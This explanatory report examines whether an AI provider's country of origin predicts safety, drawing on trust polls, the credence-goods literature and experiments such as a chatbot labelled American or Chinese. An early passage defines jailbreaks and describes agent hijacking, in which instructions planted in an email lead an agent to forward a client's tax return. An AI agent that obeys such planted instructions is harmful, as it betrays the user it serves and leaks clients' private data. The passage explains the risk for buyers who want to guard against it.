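# How users decide which AI provider to trust, and whether a provider's origin predicts safety

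## What users cannot see, and what it means for origin to predict safety

An AI provider is an organisation whose AI system a person or firm uses. Some providers develop their own models, and others run another company's model. Few users can inspect these systems, so they judge them by the developer's home country and track record, the price, and whether they can download the model. Some researchers have studied which of these factors influence users, and others, mostly separately, have tested how safe the systems are. Much of the debate is about home country, because Chinese developers now give away models that compete with ones American companies charge for.

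A hypothetical accounting firm with twelve staff wants an AI system to summarise client files and draft letters, and it has three offers. The first is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and run the model themselves. Its developer also sells access very cheaply through its own website. The second is a closed American model, whose developer keeps the weights private, so the firm would have to send its text to the developer's servers. The third comes from a European company that downloaded the Chinese model, runs it in its own data centre and charges a price between the other two.

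An afternoon's trial will show the partners which system writes the better letter, but almost nothing about where client files end up and little about the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself (model-level safeguards), and providers run others around it as filters (system-level safeguards). A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these safeguards so that the model gives help it should refuse. For accountants, the more likely danger is agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. If the system works as an agent that reads email and acts on it, an attacker can plant instructions in an email, and the agent may follow them against its user's interest, for instance by forwarding a client's tax return.

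### Why buyers go by signs

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying and an experience good after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality stays hard to judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of the field, starts with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in your trunk. Without that part, the driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. The review also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

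AI safety fits this category imperfectly. Under the strict definition, the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, but an AI provider does not diagnose its customers' needs. It also may not know how safe its own model is, since nobody can test every input. Still, as with other products in this category, customers have difficulty finding out afterwards how good the product was. If the accountants see no leak for a year, the provider may be secure, a leak may have gone unnoticed, or an attacker may not have tried yet.

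Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that customers can verify the service or that liability protects them from an inadequate one. Neither protection helps the accountants much. Downloadable weights are the closest thing they have to a way of verifying the service, but nobody can tell from billions of numbers how a model will react to a planted instruction. A contract that makes the provider pay for leaks would help, but only with leaks that somebody detects.

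Providers also choose what to disclose, and they have reason to publish flattering test results and withhold the rest. Economists call a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons". Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, created such a market in an experiment. Over ten rounds, participants worked through three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of them lemons. With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. When the researchers showed each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, people avoided lemons far more often, enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons. Even participants who saw both accuracy and data quality delegated only about 58% of their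 predictions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time.

Quality in that experiment meant accuracy and data quality, and the simulated buyers could see how a system had performed after they used it. Safety is harder to observe. Still, the result suggests that one rough signal can help buyers a good deal if it is accurate. Whether country of origin is such a signal is an empirical question.

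### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how safe and reliable a provider actually is, and trust is how far people rely on it. The standard model in organisational research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), separates the two. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. This definition fits the accountants' position fairly well.

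In this model, trust depends on how people perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a provider can be excellent at language and careless about security. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to weigh heavily early on, because people can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence takes time to gather. A first-time buyer of AI is at that early stage, and could rely on an opinion about a government in place of one about the company.

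A survey from China is consistent with this. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) asked 405 people who had used both domestic and foreign AI products about their affective trust in ChatGPT and in DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name. Affective trust covers things like willingness to share one's worries with the system. On a five-point scale, respondents with low trust in government gave DeepSeek 3.20 and ChatGPT 3.11, while those with high trust in government gave them 3.68 and 3.25. Both groups were rating the same two products, so a difference in the products' security cannot explain why the gap was larger in the high-trust group. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show that trust in government causes trust in DeepSeek, and its sample leaned towards students.

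Use is also a poor measure of trust. Mayer and colleagues note that people will cooperate with someone they distrust if they lack alternatives or if outside controls protect them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, the users doubted that their conversations would stay private, but about 47% had discussed their health with the chatbot.

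### The country as a sign

The country-of-origin effect is the change in how people judge a product when they know which country made it. According to *Advancing the country image construct*, Robert Schooler first demonstrated the effect in 1965, when people rated otherwise identical products differently depending on their stated origin. Marketing scholars have two classic explanations for the effect.

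Under the "halo" account, buyers use a country's general image to judge quality they cannot observe, so someone who has never used a Chinese model relies on their impression of China. Under the "summary" account, buyers use the country as shorthand for their experience with its products, so a programmer who has worked with four Chinese models expects the fifth to resemble them. A halo should fade as people get to know the products, while a summary can form only once they have some experience. A summary contains some evidence about the products, though for most users it will concern writing or coding and hardly ever security. A halo is informative only if a country's general image happens to correlate with the safety of its AI.

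How strong the effect looks depends a lot on the study's design. Johansson, Douglas and Nonaka (1985), in *Assessing the Impact of Country of Origin on Product Evaluations*, noted that most earlier studies had told people only the country, which makes an effect easy to find. They asked 152 graduate students in the United States and Japan to rate ten American, Japanese and German cars, both overall and on a range of attributes. When the analysis accounted for those attributes, origin had no effect on the overall ratings and only minor effects on ratings of particular attributes, such as petrol consumption. Tran and colleagues found a similar result for AI. Their respondents judged short scenarios that varied several details, including whether ChatGPT conversations went to a recipient in the United States, the European Union or China. Consent and anonymity changed the judgements, but the recipient's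 location made no detectable difference.

Cars may be a misleading precedent, though, because buyers can look up a car's petrol consumption and repair record. Published facts about the safety of an AI model are scarcer and harder to interpret, which leaves more room for a halo effect from the provider's origin. Andéhn, Gloukhovtsev and Schouten (2016), in *The Country of Origin Effect*, conclude from earlier research that where people believe a product comes from can strongly affect their judgement, even when they are mistaken. Such mistakes are easy to make with AI because one product can have several origins.

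### The layers of provenance

"Where does it come from?" has at least four answers for an AI system, and different risks go with each.

| Layer | What it settles | Risks that attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training, including model-level safeguards | Weak refusals, openness to hijacking, slanted answers, faulty code |
| Developer's home country | The laws the developer must obey | Official demands for data the developer holds; rules on what its models may say |
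| Host (whoever runs the model) | Where the text goes and which filters surround the model | Leaks, unwanted logging, missing system-level safeguards, demands from the host's own government |
| Original model | What a rebranded or further-trained model started from | Any trained behaviour that later training left in place |

If the accountants use the Chinese developer's website, their clients' files go to a company in China, and the Chinese government may be able to demand them. If they use the American model, the files go to an American company, and the same concern applies to the US government. If they use the European host, the Chinese developer doesn't receive the text, but the host does, and the authorities it answers to may be able to demand it. If the firm runs the model on a server in its own office, the text can stay in the building. However, the Chinese model's weights are the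 same in the office, in the European data centre and on the developer's website. If the developer trained the model to give an evasive answer on some subject, or failed to train it to resist planted instructions, it will have that fault wherever it runs, unless someone retrains it or puts a filter in front of it.

At least one government treats these layers differently. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, from the Czech cyber security agency, concerns devices that connect to critical and other important information systems. It exempts DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally and they cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. NÚKIB's main reasons for the warning are poor protection of data in transfer and handling, the collection of data that could help to identify users, and the Chinese legal and political environment. Nearly all of these risks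 come from the host and the home country, so the exemption is consistent, but it offers no assurance about trained behaviour. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from a Czech university's security team, adds that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless someone blocks its outside traffic, so data could still leave the organisation.

The original model is the part of a product that buyers most easily miss. In March 2026 the American coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2 under its own name, without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after people working on Kimi examined Composer 2. Cursor then confirmed it, and a vice-president told users that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model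 had gone into the Kimi base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base. A customer who chose Composer 2 to avoid Chinese models would have been using a model built on one. The share of computing power does not show how much of Kimi's behaviour survived Cursor's own training.

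### What it means to predict

A label such as "Chinese" predicts safety if someone who knows the label can guess a model's safety better than someone who does not. There are two useful ways to measure how much better.

Variance explained is the share of the differences between models that disappears once you know the label:

variance explained = between-group sum of squares ÷ total sum of squares

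Suppose that testers attack four models and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed (lower is better). The two models from country A score 10% and 30%, and the two from country B score 20% and 40%, so the overall average is 25%. The total sum of squares is the sum of each model's squared distance from that average, which is 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. The between-group sum of squares is calculated the same way, but with each model's score replaced by its country's average, 20% for A and 30% for B. Every model is then 5 points from the overall average, so the sum is 4 × 5² = 100. Country of origin therefore explains 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, of the variance. The other 80% comes from differences between models from the same country.

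The other measure is how often a buyer who chooses by label gets the safer of two models. In the example, a model from A can be paired with a model from B in four ways. The model from A is safer in three of those pairs, so the buyer gets the safer model 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A label can do well on one measure and less well on the other:

| Scores in country A | Scores in country B | Variance explained | Model from A is safer in |
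|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 20%, 40% | 20% | 3 of 4 pairs |
| 2%, 4% | 6%, 88% | 37% | 4 of 4 pairs |
| 10%, 50% | 48%, 88% | 47% | 3 of 4 pairs |

In the middle row the label is never wrong, yet it explains less of the variation than in the bottom row, where it is wrong in one of four pairs. This is because the model at 88% is very far from the other model from its own country. Squaring makes that distance count heavily, while the count of pairs depends only on which model is ahead. A firm choosing between two models will care more about the pairs, though it should also consider how much worse a wrong pick would be. In the bottom row, the difference is two percentage points.

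With few models, both measures can make a label look more predictive than it is. Four models can be split into two groups of two in only three ways. If the scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, these splits explain 80%, 20% and none of the variance, so a meaningless label would explain 33% on average, more than the country does in the first example. The 75% is also what a meaningless label would average if someone waited for the results before declaring one group safer. They would be right in four, three or two of the four cross-group pairs, depending on the split. The problem shrinks as the sample grows, and with twenty models in two groups, a meaningless label explains about 5% of the variance on average.

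### Prediction without cause

Even if a large sample showed that models from country B were less safe than models from country A, the country might not be the cause. If most developers in B release open weights and most developers in A keep theirs closed, testers may be comparing models without a provider's filters to models with them. Developers in B may also have smaller budgets for safety training. Or testers may have compared last year's models from B with this year's from A, and a year makes a large difference in this field. Comparing only similar models, such as open-weight models released within the same few months, would show how much of the gap remains.

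A buyer who only wants a quick guess can use a label like country of origin without knowing why it works, as long as their case resembles the ones testers looked at. The accountants' case might not. If the open release explains the poor scores, they gain nothing by downloading an American open-weight model instead of the Chinese one, and the European host could close much of the gap by adding good filters. They can also look up a model's release date and whether its weights are open, so they don't need the country of origin to guess either. The money and effort that went into safety training are much harder to see from outside, and the country of origin might still help them estimate those.

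## Surveys: whose AI people say they trust

Pollsters have asked people whether they trust AI from particular countries, particular AI brands, and particular governments to regulate AI. People outside China rate Chinese AI well below American AI when asked about countries, but Americans asked about brands rate DeepSeek about the same as one of its American rivals, and most have no opinion of either.

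### Countries

The London consultancy Public First asked about countries most directly, in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries published in June 2026. GZERO Media (2026) lists eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Public First did not poll in China, so its figures for Chinese AI come only from respondents in other countries.

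Respondents trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Public First compared countries by net trust, the percentage of people who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports a net trust of +22 for Japanese models and +16 for American ones. Chinese models ranked tenth, at −8.

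People favour their own country's models, so a poll that includes Americans but not Chinese people puts China at a disadvantage. A rough calculation shows that this can't explain the whole gap. Suppose that every country counts equally and that the American score includes Americans' answers. Even if every American trusted American models, the average in the other 14 countries would still be (15 × 16 − 100) ÷ 14 = +10. If Public First had added a sixteenth sample of Chinese people who all trusted Chinese models, China's score would have risen only to (15 × −8 + 100) ÷ 16, or about −1.

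Japan's first place is odd, because few people outside Japan have used a Japanese AI model. Its score probably reflects the country's general image more than experience with its AI, as the halo account of the country-of-origin effect would predict. The American score may reflect more experience, since so many people have used ChatGPT.

Net trust also doesn't show how many people hold an opinion. A score of −8 could come from a public that is mostly indifferent or from one that is deeply divided. According to The Next Web, China's score reflects both strong trust and strong distrust. Opinion of American models seems milder, since only 19% of non-Americans said they distrusted them. If net trust in that group is also around +16, about 35% trust American models and nearly half neither trust nor distrust them.

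People did not simply trust the country they thought was ahead. In 11 of the 15 countries, respondents put China ahead of the United States in AI capability. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). The size of China's lead is less clear. The Next Web writes of a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries, while Chen says at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France put China ahead, which could be less than a majority. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead, compared with 51% of Americans.

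This pattern fits Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, in which a person can rate another party's ability highly and still doubt its integrity or benevolence. But the published figures don't show whose integrity the respondents doubted. Some may distrust Chinese AI companies, while others may distrust the Chinese government and have no view of the companies.

### Brands

Every day, the American polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". They can also answer that they don't know or have no opinion. The question doesn't mention countries. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the results, based on 700 to 5,000 responses a month for each brand in each country. The table shows American adults' answers from March and April 2026, and combines "a lot" with "some" and "not much" with "not at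 all". The last column leaves out people without an opinion.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Distrust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 28% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 42% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 44% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 35% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 50% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | 55% |

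About as many American adults distrust DeepSeek, the Chinese brand, as distrust Gemini, and almost twice as many distrust Meta AI. But far fewer people have an opinion of DeepSeek, and half of those with an opinion distrust it. That is a higher share than for any American brand in the table except xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. DeepSeek also comes second to last on net trust, two points ahead of xAI, though with as few as 700 responses a month for each brand, that difference could easily be chance.

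Obscurity alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's low score. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is slightly less well known, yet among Americans who have an opinion of it, almost twice as many trust it as distrust it. DeepSeek's Chinese origin could explain why it scores lower than Anthropic, but xAI evidently hasn't gained much trust from being American. Because the comparison includes only one Chinese brand, it can't separate the effect of the country from that of everything else people have heard about the company. Some respondents may not know that DeepSeek is Chinese.

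The figures also suggest that people judge an AI product by its parent company. Among Americans who don't use AI, Meta AI is the only brand on which a majority has an opinion, and Laughlin thinks this is because they know Facebook. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted brand Morning Consult tracks, ahead of Toyota and Panasonic, and Laughlin credits it with helping Gemini's rise there. A parent company's reputation may be some evidence of how it handles data, but it is weak evidence of whether the company's newest model will follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in an email.

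Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in more countries than it does any other AI brand. ChatGPT's net trust ranges from +80.4 in Nigeria and +72.5 in India down to +3.0 in Canada, the lowest of 28 countries. Britain is at +11.2 and Australia at +6.7. The product is much the same everywhere, so most of this 77-point range must come from differences between the people answering. Some of it may arise because people in some countries give favourable answers more readily than people in others.

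The United States ranks only 21st in its trust of ChatGPT, at +18.0. This is compatible with Public First's finding that people trust models from their own country most, because Americans can prefer American models to foreign ones and still be warier of every AI model than Nigerians are. Differences in how several groups rate one product mostly reflect how they feel about AI or about surveys, so measuring a preference among countries requires comparing one group's ratings of several countries' models.

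Changes in trust over time suggest that the company matters more than its country. In the year to April 2026, net trust in Gemini rose by 31 points in Vietnam and 29 in Brazil, while ChatGPT gained about 6 and 8 points. In Australia, Gemini gained 3 points and ChatGPT lost between 6 and 7. Both products are American, so a change in how Vietnamese or Australians see the United States can't explain why Gemini did so much better. In the United States, DeepSeek lost 1.5 points of net trust over the year, less than OpenAI (2.2), Meta AI (5) or xAI (5.5).

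### Governments as regulators

The Pew Research Center, a US polling institute, asks how far people trust the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. This differs from asking whether they trust AI products from those places. A person can trust the EU's rules without having heard of a single European model, or like ChatGPT but doubt that the US government will regulate its maker effectively. The question mainly concerns one layer of provenance, the laws a developer must obey at home.

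For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,605 Americans in March 2025 and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries. The results below are medians across countries.

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Distrust of China as a regulator of AI was strongest in Japan, where 7% trusted it, and in the United States, where 13% did. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not.

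People who view a country favourably are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. The same pattern appeared for China in all 25 countries surveyed, and for the United States in every country except the United States itself, where Pew did not make this comparison. Trust also varied with political leaning. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of people on the left, although both groups were judging the same government and rules. The two groups may want different things from regulation, but it seems more likely that most of them were giving their general opinion of the United States.

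General feelings about AI also affect how much people trust regulators. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Mexico, 56% of the excited group trusted China, compared with 32% of the concerned group. Pew found a similar pattern for trust in the EU and in people's own countries, so some of the trust people express in a particular regulator reflects optimism about AI in general.

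*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a later, larger Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, conducted between February and June 2026. This time, a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). China led in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

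These figures come from different sets of countries, so they don't show that opinion reversed within a year. The 2025 median of 27% for China came from 25 countries, ten of them European, while the 43% comes from seven middle-income countries, which are only part of the survey. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, headlines China's lead but also reports that the comparison covers 12 countries and regions, about a third of the places Pew surveyed.

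General views of China have recently improved, however, while views of the United States have worsened, so people in most of the countries Pew surveyed now see China more positively (Miner, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, thinks China's better image in middle-income countries probably affects its figures on AI regulation.

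A country's image can change within months because of a trade dispute or an election, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to judge the safety of the country's AI. A model that a firm downloaded in 2025 still has the same weights and resists attacks no better or worse than it did then. A change of government or law could matter to customers who send text to the developer's servers, but the polls don't distinguish them from customers who run the model on their own computers.

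### Reasons for choosing a provider

A person who distrusts Chinese AI may still choose it if it is cheap enough. To find out how much a provider's country affects people's choices, a survey would have to make them weigh it against price, quality, privacy, openness and reputation. Morning Consult's question about trust in brands and Pew's about regulators don't require people to make that comparison.

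Keeping data within their home country mattered to over 75% of the people Public First surveyed. That preference is about where the AI is hosted, so it doesn't favour American AI over Chinese AI. On this criterion alone, a German should prefer a Chinese open-weight model on a German server to an American chatbot that sends the text to the United States. But the figure doesn't show how many respondents would pay more or accept a weaker model to keep their data in their own country.

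Morning Consult also asked 1,048 American adults about 16 criticisms of American AI companies in a separate survey on 6 May 2026. The most common criticisms were that the companies' products have spread misinformation (39%) and threaten jobs (38%). A third agreed that the companies collect and misuse personal data, so privacy worries extend to American providers too. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products. None of the 16 criticisms concerned hacking or weak safeguards, so the survey can't show whether people think about the dangers that security researchers test for.

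### How much the question matters

Many of the opinions in these polls are weakly held. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 countries, found that 66% of people regularly use AI on purpose, but about half don't feel they understand it. When people know little about a subject, small differences in how a question is asked can change the result a lot.

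A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab shows how large such differences can get. It asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly, and a majority distrusted each of them. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that 65% distrusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who did best, and around 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Yet in Morning Consult's data only 9% of Americans distrust Anthropic, and Gemini is the most trusted brand. People may well dislike executives more than products. But about three-quarters of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, so many of those who said they distrusted Amodei may not have known who he was.

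Two Morning Consult questions produced opposite results, so its polling can be quoted to show either that Americans trust the AI industry or that they distrust it. When it asked Americans in April 2026 whether they trusted particular AI brands to do the right thing, the average net trust was +8.5. When it asked in May whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14.

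People also don't consistently act on the distrust they express. Most people who told Public First they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 59% don't trust companies to manage AI responsibly, but 49% use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Some of these users may see no better alternative, and others may use a chatbot only for things they wouldn't mind a stranger reading. Either way, stated distrust predicts behaviour poorly, and usage data are a better guide to what people choose.

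Polls about countries also make origin look more important than it would be in a real choice. Public First asked about "American" or "Chinese" models in general, without giving a price, test result or company name. Johansson and colleagues noted the same weakness in early country-of-origin studies. Morning Consult's question has the opposite weakness, because it gives only the brand, and respondents may not know or remember where the company comes from. Real buyers are somewhere in between. A company's security team may look up the developer, the host and the original model, while someone who picks a model from a menu, as Cursor's customers did with Composer 2, may see only a brand name.

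## Experiments and user studies: what changes trust

Americans who tell a pollster that they distrust DeepSeek may dislike that it is Chinese, may have heard something bad about the company, or may distrust any AI they have never used. Pollsters have trouble separating these reasons because the same people often hold several at once. Experimenters can separate them by keeping the product the same and changing only what they tell people about it. If they randomly assign people to read "American" or "Chinese", the two groups will on average be alike in age, politics, experience with AI and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

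Random assignment also has limits, because it shows only the effect of what the experimenters varied, in the situation they set up. For example, an experiment can show that a label lowers people's trust in a fictional chatbot without showing that the label would change which system a firm buys.

### A chatbot labelled American or Chinese

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) report the most direct test of a provider's nationality in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026, they introduced 403 American adults to a supposedly new chatbot, described to some as "DiscoveryAI" from an American company and to others as "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both groups were actually talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sample broadly matched the US population but included more people with degrees.

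Each participant also got one of two statements at random. The political statement was that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, and the non-political one was that social media makes people stupid. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, with no neutral option. They then read about the chatbot, rated how far they trusted it and debated the statement with it for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again and judged how objective the chatbot had been.

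The debates seem to have changed people's minds. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 means full agreement. That is a rise of 0.59 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Some of this rise might have happened without any debate, because everyone started below 50 and a person who first answered 0 could only move up. But that applies to both labels, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them.

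Before the debate, Liu and colleagues measured human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity, and functionality trust, which covers competence. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect, and left functionality trust unchanged. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the American group would give a higher human-like trust rating than a random person from the Chinese group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Public First's respondents showed a similar pattern when they put China ahead in AI but trusted its models less. In the experiment, differences between the products can't explain the pattern.

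The label had no detectable effect on how far people changed their minds. Liu and colleagues could rule out a difference above 0.28 standard deviations, or about 5 points on the 100-point scale. This is a fairly loose limit, since the average shift was only about 10 points. The evidence against an effect is also weaker for the political topic, where one would most expect the label to matter. For the non-political topic, the data were about 14 times as likely if the label made no difference as if it made one, but for the political topic they were only 3.5 times as likely.

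The transcripts are consistent with this result. Liu and colleagues had a language model score all 1,209 of the participants' messages without showing it which label the writer had seen. Participants conceded points about three times as often in the later rounds as in the first, and the label made no difference to this increase. They conceded more slowly on the political topic, again under both labels. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, four in the American group and six in the Chinese group.

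Before the analysis, the researchers excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country. Everyone who remained had noticed the label, so inattention can't explain why it didn't affect persuasion. But the label's effect on trust is probably smaller in everyday use, where many people never notice where a product comes from. The exclusions may also have made the groups a little less comparable. Judging by the message counts, the American group had 181 people and the Chinese group had 222. If the groups started out equal, nearly all of the excluded people had seen the American label, perhaps because Americans expect it and so forget it more easily.

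### If people distrust a source but listen to it anyway

Liu and colleagues conclude that telling people where a chatbot comes from may do little to protect them from foreign influence. If a developer trained its model to favour its government's positions, users who knew the model's origin might be swayed about as much as users who didn't.

That goes somewhat beyond what Liu and colleagues tested. Their chatbot was polite, and China had no obvious stake in either topic. Americans might become more guarded if a Chinese chatbot defended China's position on Taiwan. Other information about a source does seem to matter. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which chatbots that seemed politically biased persuaded people less.

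It also isn't clear that the participants made a mistake. People can judge an argument about social media on its merits, whoever makes it. Trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense is a willingness to be vulnerable, and a short debate hardly makes anyone vulnerable. The accountants would be much more vulnerable if they sent client files to a provider or let its agent read their email, because they couldn't check what happened next. A small loss of human-like trust might matter more in a decision like that, which this experiment didn't include.

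The scenarios that Tran and colleagues gave to ChatGPT users come closer, because they involved sharing the users' own conversations, with details chosen at random. Moving the recipient from the United States to China raised concern by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Collecting the data without informing people raised it by 2.4 points. The country probably matters less than consent, but given the margin of error, it could matter almost as much. Average concern was 67 out of 100, so participants disliked having their conversations shared, whichever country received them.

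A more ordinary explanation for the gap between trust and persuasion is that participants rated their trust when they knew little about the chatbot except its name and country. After the debate, they could also judge it by its arguments, and the two groups didn't differ detectably in how objective they thought it was. In Johansson and colleagues' study of cars, origin likewise stopped mattering to overall ratings once the analysis accounted for the cars' attributes. However, Liu and colleagues didn't measure trust again after the debate, so they can't show that the difference in trust faded. If it did, it was because the chatbot argued well, which isn't evidence that it would keep anyone's data safe.

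### Domestic AI in China

Huang and colleagues found in a survey that Chinese users with more trust in government also had more affective trust in DeepSeek. The same respondents rated DeepSeek's competence at 3.58 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT's at 3.50, a smaller gap than in affective trust (3.44 and 3.18). Competence ratings were also higher among respondents with high trust in government, who gave DeepSeek 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62. Those with low trust rated the two about equally (3.36 and 3.38).

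"Low" here means a score of about 2.9 out of 5, which is one standard deviation below the average and close to the midpoint. People with that score were lukewarm about the government rather than hostile to it, so the survey provides little evidence about Chinese users who strongly distrust their government.

Huang and colleagues' study also can't show that DeepSeek's nationality caused the higher ratings, because it compared two real products that differ in many ways. Users in mainland China generally need a workaround such as a VPN to reach ChatGPT, which alone might make it feel less dependable. Respondents had to have used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product, but not necessarily DeepSeek and ChatGPT, so some may have been rating a product they knew only by reputation.

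The role of trust in government is just as uncertain. People who trusted the government more also rated ChatGPT higher, perhaps because some people give high ratings to everything. That wouldn't explain why the difference was larger for DeepSeek. National pride could explain it, if it raises both trust in the government and trust in a Chinese product, but the survey didn't measure national pride.

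For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, and 17 of them strongly preferred Chinese tools. A teacher compared choosing Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, to supporting her own team. An office worker preferred Chinese tools because she could seek protection as a Chinese citizen if a Chinese company mishandled her data, but wouldn't know whom to call if the data leaked to the United States.

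In one of twenty interviews, a graduate student said she used DeepSeek for most things because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But she trusted ChatGPT more for complaints about her university, because she thought the Chinese government wouldn't find out about them. The same person can therefore count a provider's country for or against it, depending on whom she wants to keep the information from. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common this reasoning is, but it is sensible because it uses a provider's country to judge who might obtain the data, not how good the product is.

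Huang and colleagues build on *The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026), which reports four studies of whether consumers adopt AI-generated content. People were more willing to use content from a domestic system when the content was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. Shen and colleagues attribute the advantage to a belief that domestic AI handles domestic matters better. They found that efforts to adapt a foreign system to the local market can shrink the advantage.

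People did not prefer domestic AI for content about other countries, so loyalty alone doesn't explain their preference. They believed domestic AI was better at content about their own country, and they may often be right, since a developer probably tests its model most thoroughly in its home language and market. Liu and colleagues found no such difference in functionality trust, but they asked Americans about the chatbot's general competence, not its knowledge of America.

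### What people want from an AI company

Researchers have also varied factors other than nationality. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, recruited 600 people in Singapore in February 2024 and asked them to rate companies described only by five short statements. Each statement had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible companies. Each participant rated 40 of them, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice. Because every combination appeared, they could estimate how much each statement by itself added to the rating.

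| Attribute | Worst version | Best-rated version | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanations of how its AI works | Full explanations | +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Doesn't envision the benefits for society and ignores customers' feedback | Envisions the benefits and uses the feedback | +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows its own internal standards | Follows international industry standards | +0.62 |
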